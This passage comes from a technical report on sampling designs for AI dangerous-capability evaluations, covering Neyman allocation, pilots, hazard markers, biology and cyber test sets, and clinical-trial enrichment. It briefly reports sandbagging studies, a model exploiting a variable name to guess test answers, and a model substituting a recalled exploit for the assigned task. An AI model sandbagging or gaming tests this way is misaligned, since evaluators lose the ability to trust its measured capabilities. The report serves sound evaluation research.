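Neyman allocation still assigns most of the tests to ordinary tasks, because they make up 98% of the population and even a small error in their estimated rate affects the overall estimate. Equal allocation estimates the overall rate almost as precisely and the hazard-prone rate more precisely, and the evaluator can use it without knowing any rates beforehand.

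The best rule depends on the question. Suppose an evaluator tests each model in the running example on 500 tasks per stratum. On hazard-prone tasks, the gap between the models is 15 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the evaluator would almost certainly detect it. The gap between their overall rates is 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.20, so the evaluator would often miss it. Reporting only the overall rates would therefore leave out the clearer result, the gap on hazard-prone tasks.

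The standard errors in the table use the true rates, which a real evaluator does not know. An evaluator who runs 772 ordinary tasks has a 46% chance of seeing no successes. The estimated variance for that stratum would then be zero, even though its true rate could be as high as 0.39% by the rule of three. Ordinary tasks could therefore add as much as 0.38 percentage points to the overall rate, and the evaluator should report that limit alongside the estimate.

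Costs may also differ between strata, for example if a virologist has to grade the hazard-prone tasks while software grades the rest. If one test in stratum h costs c_h, the best allocation makes the number of tests in each stratum proportional to W_h σ_h/√c_h. Suppose a hazard-prone test costs 25 times as much as an ordinary one. For the price of the Neyman design in the table, the evaluator could run about 154 hazard-prone tests and 2,600 ordinary ones, which would cut the standard error of the overall rate from 0.13 to 0.10 points. The standard error of the hazard-prone rate would rise from 3.0 to 3.7 points, so the Neyman design is better if that rate matters most.

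### Why allocation matters more than stratifying

Researchers used these rules to test machine-learning models before the recent work on language models. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) applied them to image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They grouped images by how likely the classifier was to label them correctly, and on some datasets their accuracy estimates were ten times as efficient as those from simple random sampling.

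An appendix by Fogliato and colleagues gives the standard proof that the gain has two parts. For a large population, moving from a simple random sample to proportional allocation reduces the variance by

(1/n) Σ W_h (p_h − p)²,

which depends on how far the strata's success rates lie from the overall rate p. Moving from proportional to Neyman allocation reduces it by a further

(1/n) Σ W_h (σ_h − σ̄)²,

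where σ̄ is the weighted average of the strata's standard deviations.

In the running example, the first step removes about a quarter of the original variance and the second removes about half of the original. The strata's success rates differ greatly, but only 2% of tasks have a rate far from the average, so separating them out achieves little. Under proportional allocation, those tasks account for 81% of the remaining variance but receive only 2% of the tests, so most of the gain comes from testing them more. An evaluator who has already run a simple random sample can get roughly the benefit of proportional allocation by weighting the strata afterwards, but can't get the larger benefit without running more tests.

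Neyman allocation can also make estimates less accurate if the estimated standard deviations are wrong. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation based on the classifier's own confidence increased the squared error by 38% compared with simple random sampling. Neyman allocation halved the error when they used predictions from a stronger model, adjusted to match observed accuracy. Proportional allocation is safer because it uses only the strata's sizes.

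### When a pilot finds no successes

Neyman allocation requires the success rates that the evaluation is meant to measure. An evaluator can run a pilot on a few tasks from each stratum to estimate the standard deviations for the formula, but this can fail badly when successes are rare.

Suppose the evaluator uses 100 of the 1,000 tests for a pilot, with 50 in each stratum. If the model succeeds on 0.1% of ordinary tasks, it has a 95% chance of failing all 50 in the pilot. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum is then zero, and the formula assigns all 900 remaining tests to the hazard-prone stratum.

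The final result would look much more precise than it is. With 950 hazard-prone tests and 50 ordinary ones, the evaluator would typically estimate an overall rate of 0.60%, with a 95% interval of 0.54% to 0.66%, which excludes the true rate of 0.70%. In most of the remaining 5% of cases, the pilot contains one success on an ordinary task, which gives an estimated rate of 2% instead of 0.1%. The formula then allocates too few of the remaining tests to the hazard-prone stratum, only about 6%.

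Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that use a pilot to decide how many people to assign to the treatment and control groups. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, the equal split is more precise whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. Extreme outcomes make the pilot's estimates of the standard deviations even less reliable, and rare successes have a similar effect.

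### Smoothing and minimum allocations

The simplest protection is to give every stratum a minimum number of tests, regardless of the pilot results. Cai and Rafi's version of the rule also uses an equal split if either estimated standard deviation is zero. An equal split would work well in the running example, where it is nearly as precise as the ideal allocation.

Another remedy is smoothing, or pulling extreme estimates toward more moderate values. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and puts the midpoint into the Neyman formula. For two groups, this minimises the largest loss of precision consistent with the pilot. A small pilot gives wide intervals and a nearly equal split, and the design approaches Neyman allocation as the pilot grows.

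The same calculation works for two strata if the evaluator multiplies each standard deviation by the stratum's share. After no successes in 50 ordinary tasks, a 95% interval for the success rate runs from zero to about 7%, so the midpoint of the standard deviation's range is about 0.13 rather than zero. If the 50 hazard-prone tasks produced 15 successes, the rule would assign that stratum about 59 of the 900 remaining tests. Including the pilot, there would be 109 hazard-prone tests and 891 ordinary ones, and the standard error for the overall rate would be about 0.14 percentage points. That is close to the ideal of 0.13, even though the naive rule fails with the same pilot results.

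Yamin also recommends a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations, which is 100 for a total of 1,000, the size used here. In simulations based on four field experiments, with a pilot of 30, the naive rule's average loss of precision was infinite in six of nine settings because it sometimes left a group with no observations. The cautious rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than the balanced design. However, the balanced design was already within 6% of the ideal in those experiments, so they do not test how quickly the cautious rule adapts when standard deviations differ as much as they do for rare hazards.

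Reusing the pilot's results in the final estimate can bias it. A stratum that happens to show no successes early on may receive few further tests, so its low estimate goes uncorrected, while a stratum with an unusually high early estimate receives more tests, which tend to correct it. When successes are rare, this makes the overall estimate too low on average, understating the model's hazardous capability. One solution is to calculate separate estimates from the pilot and the main sample and average them with weights fixed before testing begins.

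### Adjusting the allocation during the test

An evaluator can also update the allocation after every result. If stratum h has already had n_h tests, one more reduces the variance by

W_h² σ_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)].

Always sampling next from the stratum that would reduce the variance most gives the best possible allocation if the standard deviations are known. When they are estimated, this rule can wrongly abandon a stratum after a few failures, as can also happen when a pilot sets the allocation.

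*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids this by using posterior sampling. The method starts with an initial probability distribution over each stratum's variance and updates it with each result. Before every test, it draws one variance per stratum at random from these distributions, calculates the reductions, and chooses the stratum with the largest reduction. A stratum with few tests has a wide distribution, so its drawn variance will sometimes be high enough to earn it another test, even if all its results have been failures. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the allocation approaches Neyman's.

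One of their simulations resembles the problem of rare hazards. It has five strata. The largest contains half the population and has a 2% error rate, while the smallest contains 1% of the population and has a 35% error rate. Over budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests, the squared error of each method compared with ideal Neyman allocation was as follows:

| Method | Squared error, as a multiple of the ideal |
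|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 |
| Pilot followed by naive Neyman allocation | 3.8–37.9 |
| Naive updating after every test | 4.7–78.8 |

Morikawa and colleagues found a similar pattern on real data. A text classifier labelled online comments, which were divided into five strata by the classifier's confidence. TS-Neyman's squared error stayed within about 8% of the ideal allocation's. The naive pilot method's error was 1.3 times the ideal with 100 tests and 15.7 times with 2,000, because the extra tests mostly went to the wrong strata. With 2,000 tests, the ideal allocation used 703 on the fifth of comments the classifier was least confident about, TS-Neyman used 695, and naive updating used 1,506.

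These results support adaptive allocation, but equal allocation also did reasonably well and is much simpler. The lowest error rate in the simulation was 2%, twenty times the 0.1% rate on ordinary tasks in the running example. At that lower rate, the initial guess about the variance would influence the allocation for longer. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that minimising the error of an overall average can leave too few tests for small groups that matter for safety. They recommend setting a minimum quota for each stratum and reporting results for groups chosen in advance.

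### Learning from a shared pilot

When a model attempts the same task repeatedly, the evaluator can treat each task as a stratum and decide how many attempts to give it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, begin with a pilot that gives every task the same number of attempts. They then estimate each task's variance with a statistical model that pools information across tasks. Even a task on which every pilot attempt failed gets a positive estimated variance, which depends partly on results from the other tasks. Every task also gets at least one new attempt after the pilot.

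They tested this on 107 combinations of a language model and a benchmark in mathematics, science or coding, estimating the true success rates from 1,024 answers per question. Compared with giving every task the same number of attempts, their method reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with a budget of eight attempts per task, and by 33.6% with 64. With perfect knowledge of the success rates, the reduction would have been about 60%. A version that used the raw pilot results reduced the variance by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though Shen and colleagues chose its settings with hindsight.

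Their method also had a slightly lower error than a version of TS-Neyman adapted to the same problem. It is easier to run too, because the evaluator can make many attempts at once. With TS-Neyman, the evaluator must wait for the result of each attempt before starting the next, which is slow if a task takes hours.

The method increased the variance for one of the 107 combinations, by up to 2.4%. The model almost always succeeded or almost always failed on most of those tasks, so a short pilot revealed little about which tasks had varying results. A set of hazardous tasks could have the same problem, because success rates could be near zero on most of them. The method also applies to a fixed set of questions and doesn't make that set more representative.

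### Using a cheaper model to form the strata

Another way to avoid a pilot is to learn about the tasks from a different model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller or weaker model, called a surrogate, to answer each question ten times, then measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The method puts questions on which all ten answers agree in one stratum and divides the rest into four strata of equal size by how much the answers differ.

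The surrogate also supplies a stand-in for the standard deviation. If a_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that match its most common answer in stratum h, the number of tests is proportional to

N_h × (√(a_h(1 − a_h)) + 0.75).

Smoothing with the constant 0.75 prevents a stratum from losing its tests because the surrogate's predictions seem certain. Each stratum also receives at least one test.

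Liu and colleagues evaluated the method on four general benchmarks of academic knowledge, reasoning and image understanding. With 70 graded answers, it reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers to reach the same precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, for example, 22 graded answers gave as precise an estimate as 30 randomly sampled ones.

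A separate comparison on one benchmark kept the strata fixed to measure how much of this improvement came from allocation. Proportional allocation reduced the squared error by 8.6% on average, equal allocation by 9.1%, and the surrogate-based rule by 16.3%. Ideal Neyman allocation would have reduced it by 17.2%, so the surrogate-based rule achieved nearly the largest reduction possible with those strata. The possible reduction in the running example is much larger, about 77%, because its strata differ far more and its marker is perfect.

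The settings would need to change for rare hazards. With a constant of 0.75, a task in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be sampled as one in the most certain stratum, while the running example needs a ratio of about 14. Even with the true standard deviations, adding the same constant would give the hazard-prone stratum about 31 of the 1,000 tests instead of 228, and raise the standard error of the overall rate from 0.13 to 0.19 points.

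Testing a weaker model may also give little warning of a new capability. If the model fails or refuses in the same way all ten times, the method places the task in the same stratum as the easy questions because the answers agree. The weighted estimate would still be correct on average, as Liu and colleagues prove for any choice of strata, but hazardous tasks would receive too few tests.

### What has been tried on hazardous tasks

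None of the adaptive or surrogate-based methods described here has been tested on hazardous tasks by its developers. The largest practical use, *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a general evaluation of 304 models on Chinese-language questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It uses 5% of each stratum as a pilot and then applies the cost-adjusted Neyman rule. This cut the estimated cost from $69,000 to $20,700, and in a check on 50 models, its rankings correlated at 0.96 with those from the full question set. These results are relative to asking every question, so they do not show how much of the saving a simple random sample would have achieved. Accurate rankings of general ability are also weak evidence that the system would detect a rare hazardous success.

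Safety researchers have used simpler forms of stratification. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well models resist prompts designed to get past their safeguards, using 200 prompts for each type of attack. It samples categories of harm in proportion to their share of the full collection, so a category that makes up 2% of the collection would receive only four prompts per attack type. If attacks in that category succeeded 30% of the time, there would be a 24% chance of seeing no successes among those four prompts.

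## Choosing hazard-prone tasks for an enriched subset

An enriched subset depends on its marker more than a stratified test set does, because hazard-prone tasks the marker misses go untested and the results don't show that they were left out.

### Asking experts what blocks an attacker

Experts usually start by listing the steps of an attack, working out which ones currently stop people, and choosing tasks that require those steps. Gekker and colleagues look for abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work or let an attack grow much larger. In their example, software developers might attack the power plant or similar site where they work. These developers can already program and already know the network, so tasks in general programming or in researching the target from outside would be poor choices. They may not know how to move undetected between computers inside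 the network, so tasks that require this are better.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning in biology. It hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially hands-on knowledge that people rarely write down and working out why experiments fail, so four of its tests cover these skills. For experts trying to create something new, it considers pathogen design an important obstacle and uses different tests.

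Choosing tasks by expert analysis connects a score to a way of causing harm, and it works even for abilities that no model has shown yet. In a 2025 call for proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general precursors such as coding, and it most favored tests of key bottlenecks. But the subset will miss the danger if the experts have misjudged the bottleneck or a model finds a way around it.

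Experts also disagree. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), three chemistry specialists rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 had helped them. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. Judgements about tasks could differ as widely, so at least two experts should label each task independently, and the evaluator should report how often they agree.

### Using test results, classifiers and past failures

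Another model's results can replace some of this judgement. Anthropic built a test of exploit development from 50 categories of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. Every task starts from a real crash, so nobody had to guess where the flaws were. However, the test contains only flaws that the earlier model could find.

The marker can also come from ordinary software. Fuzzing tools feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and Anthropic used known crashes from such tools to select roughly 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory-related crash in 78.7% of trials, but it took control of the program's execution on only 17 targets (about 2%). Selecting tasks by a marker can therefore make one kind of success common while a more serious kind stays rare.

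A classifier can quickly score every task in a log by the same rule, and because the scores are graded, the evaluator can move the cut-off. AI companies already run classifiers that block dangerous requests, but they often accept false alarms for the sake of safety. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than those on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers them just as robust. If Anthropic is right, most of the requests that the older safeguards blocked did not need blocking, and a test set drawn from them would have contained many harmless tasks.

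Past failures include successful red-team attacks, incidents, and prompts that earlier models handled badly. They prove that the hazard is real but, as with OpenAI's difficult prompts, may not show where the next model will go wrong.

### Choosing the right difficulty

A task can be relevant to a hazard and still reveal little because it is too easy or too hard. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, explains why. In a common version, a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

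P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The information that one attempt gives about θ is

a²P(1 − P).

The information an attempt gives about ability, P(1 − P), is largest when the success rate P is 50%. An attempt gives 36% as much information at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 4% as much at 1%. The evaluator would therefore need about 25 tasks at a 1% success rate to learn as much as from one task at 50%. Neyman allocation also depends on P(1 − P).

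To check whether a model has reached a threshold, the evaluator should choose tasks that a model exactly at the threshold would solve about half the time. A much weaker model will fail most of them and a much stronger one will solve most of them, so either result clearly shows which side of the threshold the model is on. Gekker and colleagues also recommend including some tasks below the threshold to show whether models are approaching it.

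The relevant difficulty is difficulty for models, which people predict poorly. A common measure of difficulty for hacking challenges is how long the first human team took to solve them. Gekker and colleagues point out that this time overstates the difficulty of some cryptography challenges, which are easy to understand but need hours of computation to try every key.

Expert predictions can also be wrong. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 attacks on real software and hardware, groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor:

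| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If the labels matched the difficulty for models, success rates would fall from each row to the next. Sol's success rate was nearly flat until the last group, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The zeros in the last row are weak evidence because the group has only seven challenges. If these were a random sample of similar challenges, a model with a true success rate of 35% would have about a 5% chance of failing all seven.

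An evaluator can instead estimate difficulty by running several reference models on each task. This works less well if the tasks draw on unrelated abilities, because the formula represents each model's ability with a single number.

### Hazard-specific test sets in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, written and reviewed by specialists. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed it with the Center for AI Safety, chose methods that could be used for both legitimate research and misuse. It left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, so the test is enriched for worrying skills but doesn't cover the most dangerous ones. To score a point, a model must select every true statement in a list and no false ones.

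Specialists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. When the test came out in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with, according to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

OpenAI gives VCT and three other tests to GPT-6 Astra. The model refuses some questions, so the table shows its score first with refusals counted as failures, then with them counted as successes.

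| Test | Questions | Human score used as a threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.8%–63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | 54% (80th percentile of 19 experts) | 41.4%–45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3%–90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | 48.4%–63.5% |

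For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions per procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. The questions in ProtocolQA concern serious errors in well-known published procedures. Astra beat the experts' threshold on TroubleshootingBench but missed it on ProtocolQA, so the choice of tasks within one field can decide whether a model appears to exceed expert level.

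The human scores are also uncertain. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on two or three people. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only some of the questions, so a claim that a model beats every expert may be based on different questions for each expert.

Questions on more hazardous subjects aren't necessarily harder, so an evaluator needs to label hazard and difficulty separately. SecureBio has one test on pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying and another on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the first and 56.2% on the second. Because the tests use different questions, these scores don't show that the model knows more about dangerous pathogens than about common laboratory methods.

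WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is an older set of multiple-choice questions meant to measure hazardous knowledge. Gekker and colleagues criticise its scoring because a model gets the same credit for understanding an answer, guessing it or eliminating the alternatives. A model that works through 90% of a process correctly but makes a mistake at the end gets no credit. OpenAI now uses WMDP to study sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Astra scored 84.8% normally and 68.9% when told to underperform.

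### Hazard-specific test sets in cybersecurity

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system or decode a file to recover a hidden piece of text. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI chose public challenges with a working environment, and an in-house specialist sorted them by the skill they required. Challenges above high-school level had to involve at least two linked steps and could not be ones a model could solve by copying from a textbook. By then OpenAI reported results only for the professional level, where GPT-5.5 had also reached the ceiling. The set still included a category of "miscellaneous" challenges, which Gekker and colleagues find only loosely connected to attacks.

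CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, each based on a real flaw in a web application, but OpenAI ran only 34 of them because of technical problems. Missing tasks can skew the score if they differ from the rest, for example because complicated applications are harder both to set up and to attack. The evaluator should list the missing tasks and calculate the score twice, counting them all as failed and then all as solved. With six of 40 tasks missing, the two scores differ by 15 percentage points.

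Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole operation in a simulated network. OpenAI uses 15 scenarios and counts one as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.5 passed 14. Each scenario is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the apparent drop from 80% to 73% between the first two models is a difference of one scenario.

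A set that covers several bottlenecks needs a separate score for each. Irregular runs 22 short challenges in three areas. Astra had a higher average success rate than Sol in simulated network attacks (100% versus 94%) and in finding and exploiting flaws (100% versus 85%), but nearly the same rate in evading detection (52% versus 51%). If a particular attacker's bottleneck is evading detection, then by this measure Astra adds little more to the risk from that attacker than Sol does, even though its overall score is higher.

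### What an imperfect marker does

Two figures describe a marker's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly hazard-prone tasks that it flags, and specificity is the share of other tasks that it correctly leaves unflagged. If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and π is prevalence, the share of flagged tasks that are truly hazard-prone is

sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

Suppose the marker in the running example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Out of 100,000 tasks, 2,000 are hazard-prone, and the marker flags 1,600 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 98,000, which is 1,960 tasks. Only 1,600 of the 3,560 flagged tasks, or 45%, are therefore hazard-prone. If prevalence were 0.2% instead of 2%, only about 7% of the tasks flagged by the same marker would be hazard-prone.

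The next table gives the newer model's results, assuming the model does equally well on the hazard-prone tasks that the marker finds and on those it misses.

| Tasks | Share of population | Truly hazard-prone | Newer model: hazardous success | Share of its hazardous successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.56% | 45% | 13.5% | 69% |
| Unflagged | 96.44% | 0.41% | 0.22% | 31% |

False positives dilute the subset with harmless tasks. The newer model succeeds on 30% of hazard-prone tasks but only 13.5% of flagged ones. If the evaluator had set a threshold of 20% for hazard-prone tasks, the diluted score would fall below it and the evaluator would wrongly clear the model. Experts can prevent this by checking the flagged tasks and removing the harmless ones before any model attempts them.

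False negatives are harder to deal with because they never enter the test. About 31% of the newer model's hazardous successes come from unflagged tasks, compared with 39% for the older model, which has a larger share of its successes on ordinary tasks. Raising the marker's sensitivity to 95% would cut the newer model's figure to 18%, but even a perfect marker would leave out the 14% that come from ordinary tasks.

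### Validating the marker

To measure these error rates, the evaluator needs a more reliable judgement of which tasks are hazard-prone. This usually comes from experts who study each task closely without knowing whether the marker flagged it. The experts need random samples of both flagged and unflagged tasks, because checking only flagged tasks would show how many are false alarms but not how many hazard-prone tasks the marker missed.

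SecureBio's BioTIER contains 542 prompts that experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. An evaluator could use it to estimate a classifier's sensitivity and specificity on biology prompts, but not the share of flagged tasks that are hazardous in real use, because that share depends on how common hazardous tasks are.

The most direct check on the unflagged tasks is to run the tested model on some of them. In the running example, the newer model has a 51% chance of producing no hazardous success on 300 random unflagged tasks. If it produced none, the success rate on unflagged tasks could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, unflagged tasks would account for two-thirds of all the model's hazardous successes.

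An audit of about 1,340 unflagged tasks would have a 95% chance of containing at least one success. One success would show that the model can succeed outside the flagged group, but not how often. To estimate the success rate with a relative error of about 30%, the evaluator needs around 11 successes, which means testing roughly 5,000 tasks.

Experts can also audit the labels without running the model, so the result doesn't depend on any particular model's ability. About 0.41% of unflagged tasks are hazard-prone, so an expert who examines 300 of them has a 29% chance of finding none, and one who examines about 720 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, the audit can't reveal a model's successes on tasks that the experts also believe to be harmless.

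If the marker gives each task a score, the evaluator can concentrate on tasks just below the cut-off. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of the unflagged tasks contains three-quarters of the hazard-prone tasks the marker missed. The newer model would succeed on about 1% of tasks in that tenth, so the chance of seeing no successes in 300 tests there would be less than 5%. The evaluator should still test some of the remaining tasks, because the marker may give very low scores to a whole type of attack.

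A second marker of a different kind can also find tasks that the first one missed. If a classifier misses 20% of hazard-prone tasks and an expert screen misses 30%, together they miss 6% if their errors are independent. The errors probably overlap, because both methods are likely to be based on the same past attacks.

The evaluator has to repeat the validation for later models, because a marker based on what earlier models could do may stop working when a new model succeeds in a different way.

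### When one model's results select the tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs the older model once on 1,000 hazard-prone tasks and keeps the ones on which it succeeds. The older model has a 55% chance of success on 200 tasks and a 5% chance on the other 800, which gives the usual average of 15%, so it succeeds on about 150. Its score on those tasks is 100% because the evaluator kept only its successes, but these were partly due to luck. On a second run it would succeed on only about 42% of them. This is regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

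If the evaluator then tests the newer model on the selected tasks and compares the result with the original 100%, almost any model will look safer. Rerunning the older model on those tasks removes the effect of luck from its score, but the comparison may still be unfair. Suppose the newer model has a 30% chance of success on every task. It would score 30% on the selected tasks against the older model's 42%, even though it is twice as hazardous over all 1,000 tasks.

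The bias is in the opposite direction when a test's designers keep only tasks that an existing model failed. In the same example, the older model would score zero on the 850 tasks it failed, but about 10% if it were run on them again. Part of any improvement its successor showed over that zero would therefore not reflect greater capability.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a set of adversarial prompts for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests. Other AI systems wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half of the prompts come from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. These prompts help show whether Astra has learned to resist attacks other than those it trained on, but they don't make the comparison with the older models fair.

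One remedy is to select tasks using a model that is not part of the comparison, or several models from different developers. Another is to use the first run to divide the tasks into two groups, those it would have selected and those it would have excluded, and sample from both. In the example, the older model's later success rates are about 42% on the 150 selected tasks and 10% on the other 850. Weighting these rates by group size gives the correct average of 15%, compared with 30% for the newer model.

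### Refusals

Tasks can also drop out after selection because the model refuses them. On SecureBio's test about high-concern pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those questions may have been easier.

Counting refusals first as failures and then as successes gives lower and upper limits on the score, as in the table of biology tests. This range can be too wide to be useful. On the tacit knowledge test, it runs from 63% to 90%, so the score could be on either side of the 80% threshold. A better solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic did for several of its biology tests of Mythos 5.1. Without such a version, the evaluator can compare models on the questions that all of them answered, although this again changes which tasks the result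 represents.

### Leaked tasks

A model that has seen a task or its solution in training may succeed from memory. OpenAI reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser component. It believes that leaks may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled.

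Even so, the capability was real. OpenAI needed a new version to separate memory from skill, so it built one from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

The same doubt applies to other tests based on published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. Evaluators could show how much memory contributed by scoring vulnerabilities published before each model's training cutoff separately from those published after it.

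New tasks are the best protection, but they are expensive. Evaluators can also alter existing tasks. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the changes are large enough when connecting the altered task to the original is harder than solving the altered task. Open Philanthropy recommends keeping part of a test set private and comparing scores on the public and private parts.

Answers can leak through the test environment as well. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one was correct. Some intermediate versions of Astra worked this out from a variable name in the software. A model that knows this can score 20% by guessing, and the threshold was only 30%. OpenAI retired the test, although Astra's final score was zero. Reading the transcripts of successful attempts is often the only way to discover such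 shortcuts.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench for this reason, and Anthropic has retired CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. A member of SecureBio's AI team describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

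On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5. An attempt at a 98% success rate gives only about 8% as much information about ability as one at 50%. The result proves that Mythos 5.1 has the capability, but the test can't show whether a later model is much better.

The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key has errors. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although Astra scored 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as successes.

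Finer scoring can keep a test useful for longer. Partial credit distinguishes models that fail at different stages, and measuring the resources used per success distinguishes models that all succeed. On a set of 262 programs to reverse-engineer, OpenAI found that Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, and produced about a quarter as much text as Sol. Eventually the evaluator needs harder tasks. Running the same few models on both the old and new sets shows how the two scales relate, so that a lower score on the harder set isn't mistaken for a loss of capability.

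## How much enrichment saves, and when clinical-trial methods apply

Many drugs help only some of the people who have a disease, so medical statisticians have worked out how much smaller a trial can be if it enrolls likely responders. Regulators have published advice on what such a trial can show. These methods could help an evaluator compare two models on a rare hazardous capability. No published work appears to have used them this way, so the case for them rests on reasoning from the medical literature.

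### Three kinds of enrichment in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment as using any patient characteristic, chosen in advance, to select people in whom a drug's effect is easier to detect. It covers three approaches.

Some trials reduce variability unrelated to the drug. In hypertension trials of the 1960s and 1970s, the US Veterans Administration gave prospective patients placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce. It enrolled only people whose urine glowed at two consecutive visits, because they were likely to keep taking their tablets.

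Prognostic enrichment means selecting patients who are likely to suffer the event the drug is meant to prevent. A drug that halves mortality might cut it from 10% to 5% in high-risk patients and from 1% to 0.5% in low-risk patients. A trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would need about 430 high-risk patients per treatment group, or about 4,700 low-risk ones. An early trial of enalapril, a heart failure drug, showed a survival benefit with only 253 patients, who were so ill that 44% of the placebo group died within six months. Later trials in healthier patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people.

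Predictive enrichment selects patients who are more likely to respond to a drug. Trastuzumab, for example, binds to the protein HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. It extended median survival by about five months in patients with these cancers. FDA estimates that a trial in all patients with metastatic breast cancer would have shown a gain of less than two months.

Trials that use predictive enrichment can enrol only marker-positive patients, or enrol marker-negative patients too and analyse the two groups separately. FDA accepts the marker-positive design when there is a strong reason to think the drug does nothing for other patients. Vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, shrank tumours in 11 of 16 patients with a particular mutation and in none of five without it. Five failures alone are compatible with a response rate as high as 45%, but the drug blocks the protein that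 the mutated gene produces, which gave a biological reason to expect no benefit without the mutation. The main trial enrolled only patients who had it. When the evidence is weaker, FDA encourages developers to include some marker-negative patients.

### The sample-size ratio

The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the drug's effect. Let g be the share of patients who are marker-positive, δ the effect on them, and r the effect on marker-negative patients as a fraction of δ. In a trial that ignores the marker, the average effect is

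gδ + (1 − g)rδ = δ[g + (1 − g)r].

If outcomes vary equally in both trials, the variance cancels out, and the unselected trial needs

1/[g + (1 − g)r]²

times as many patients as the enriched one. The statisticians Simon and Maitournam analysed this ratio in 2004, and FDA uses their work for the following figures, which assume a perfectly accurate marker:

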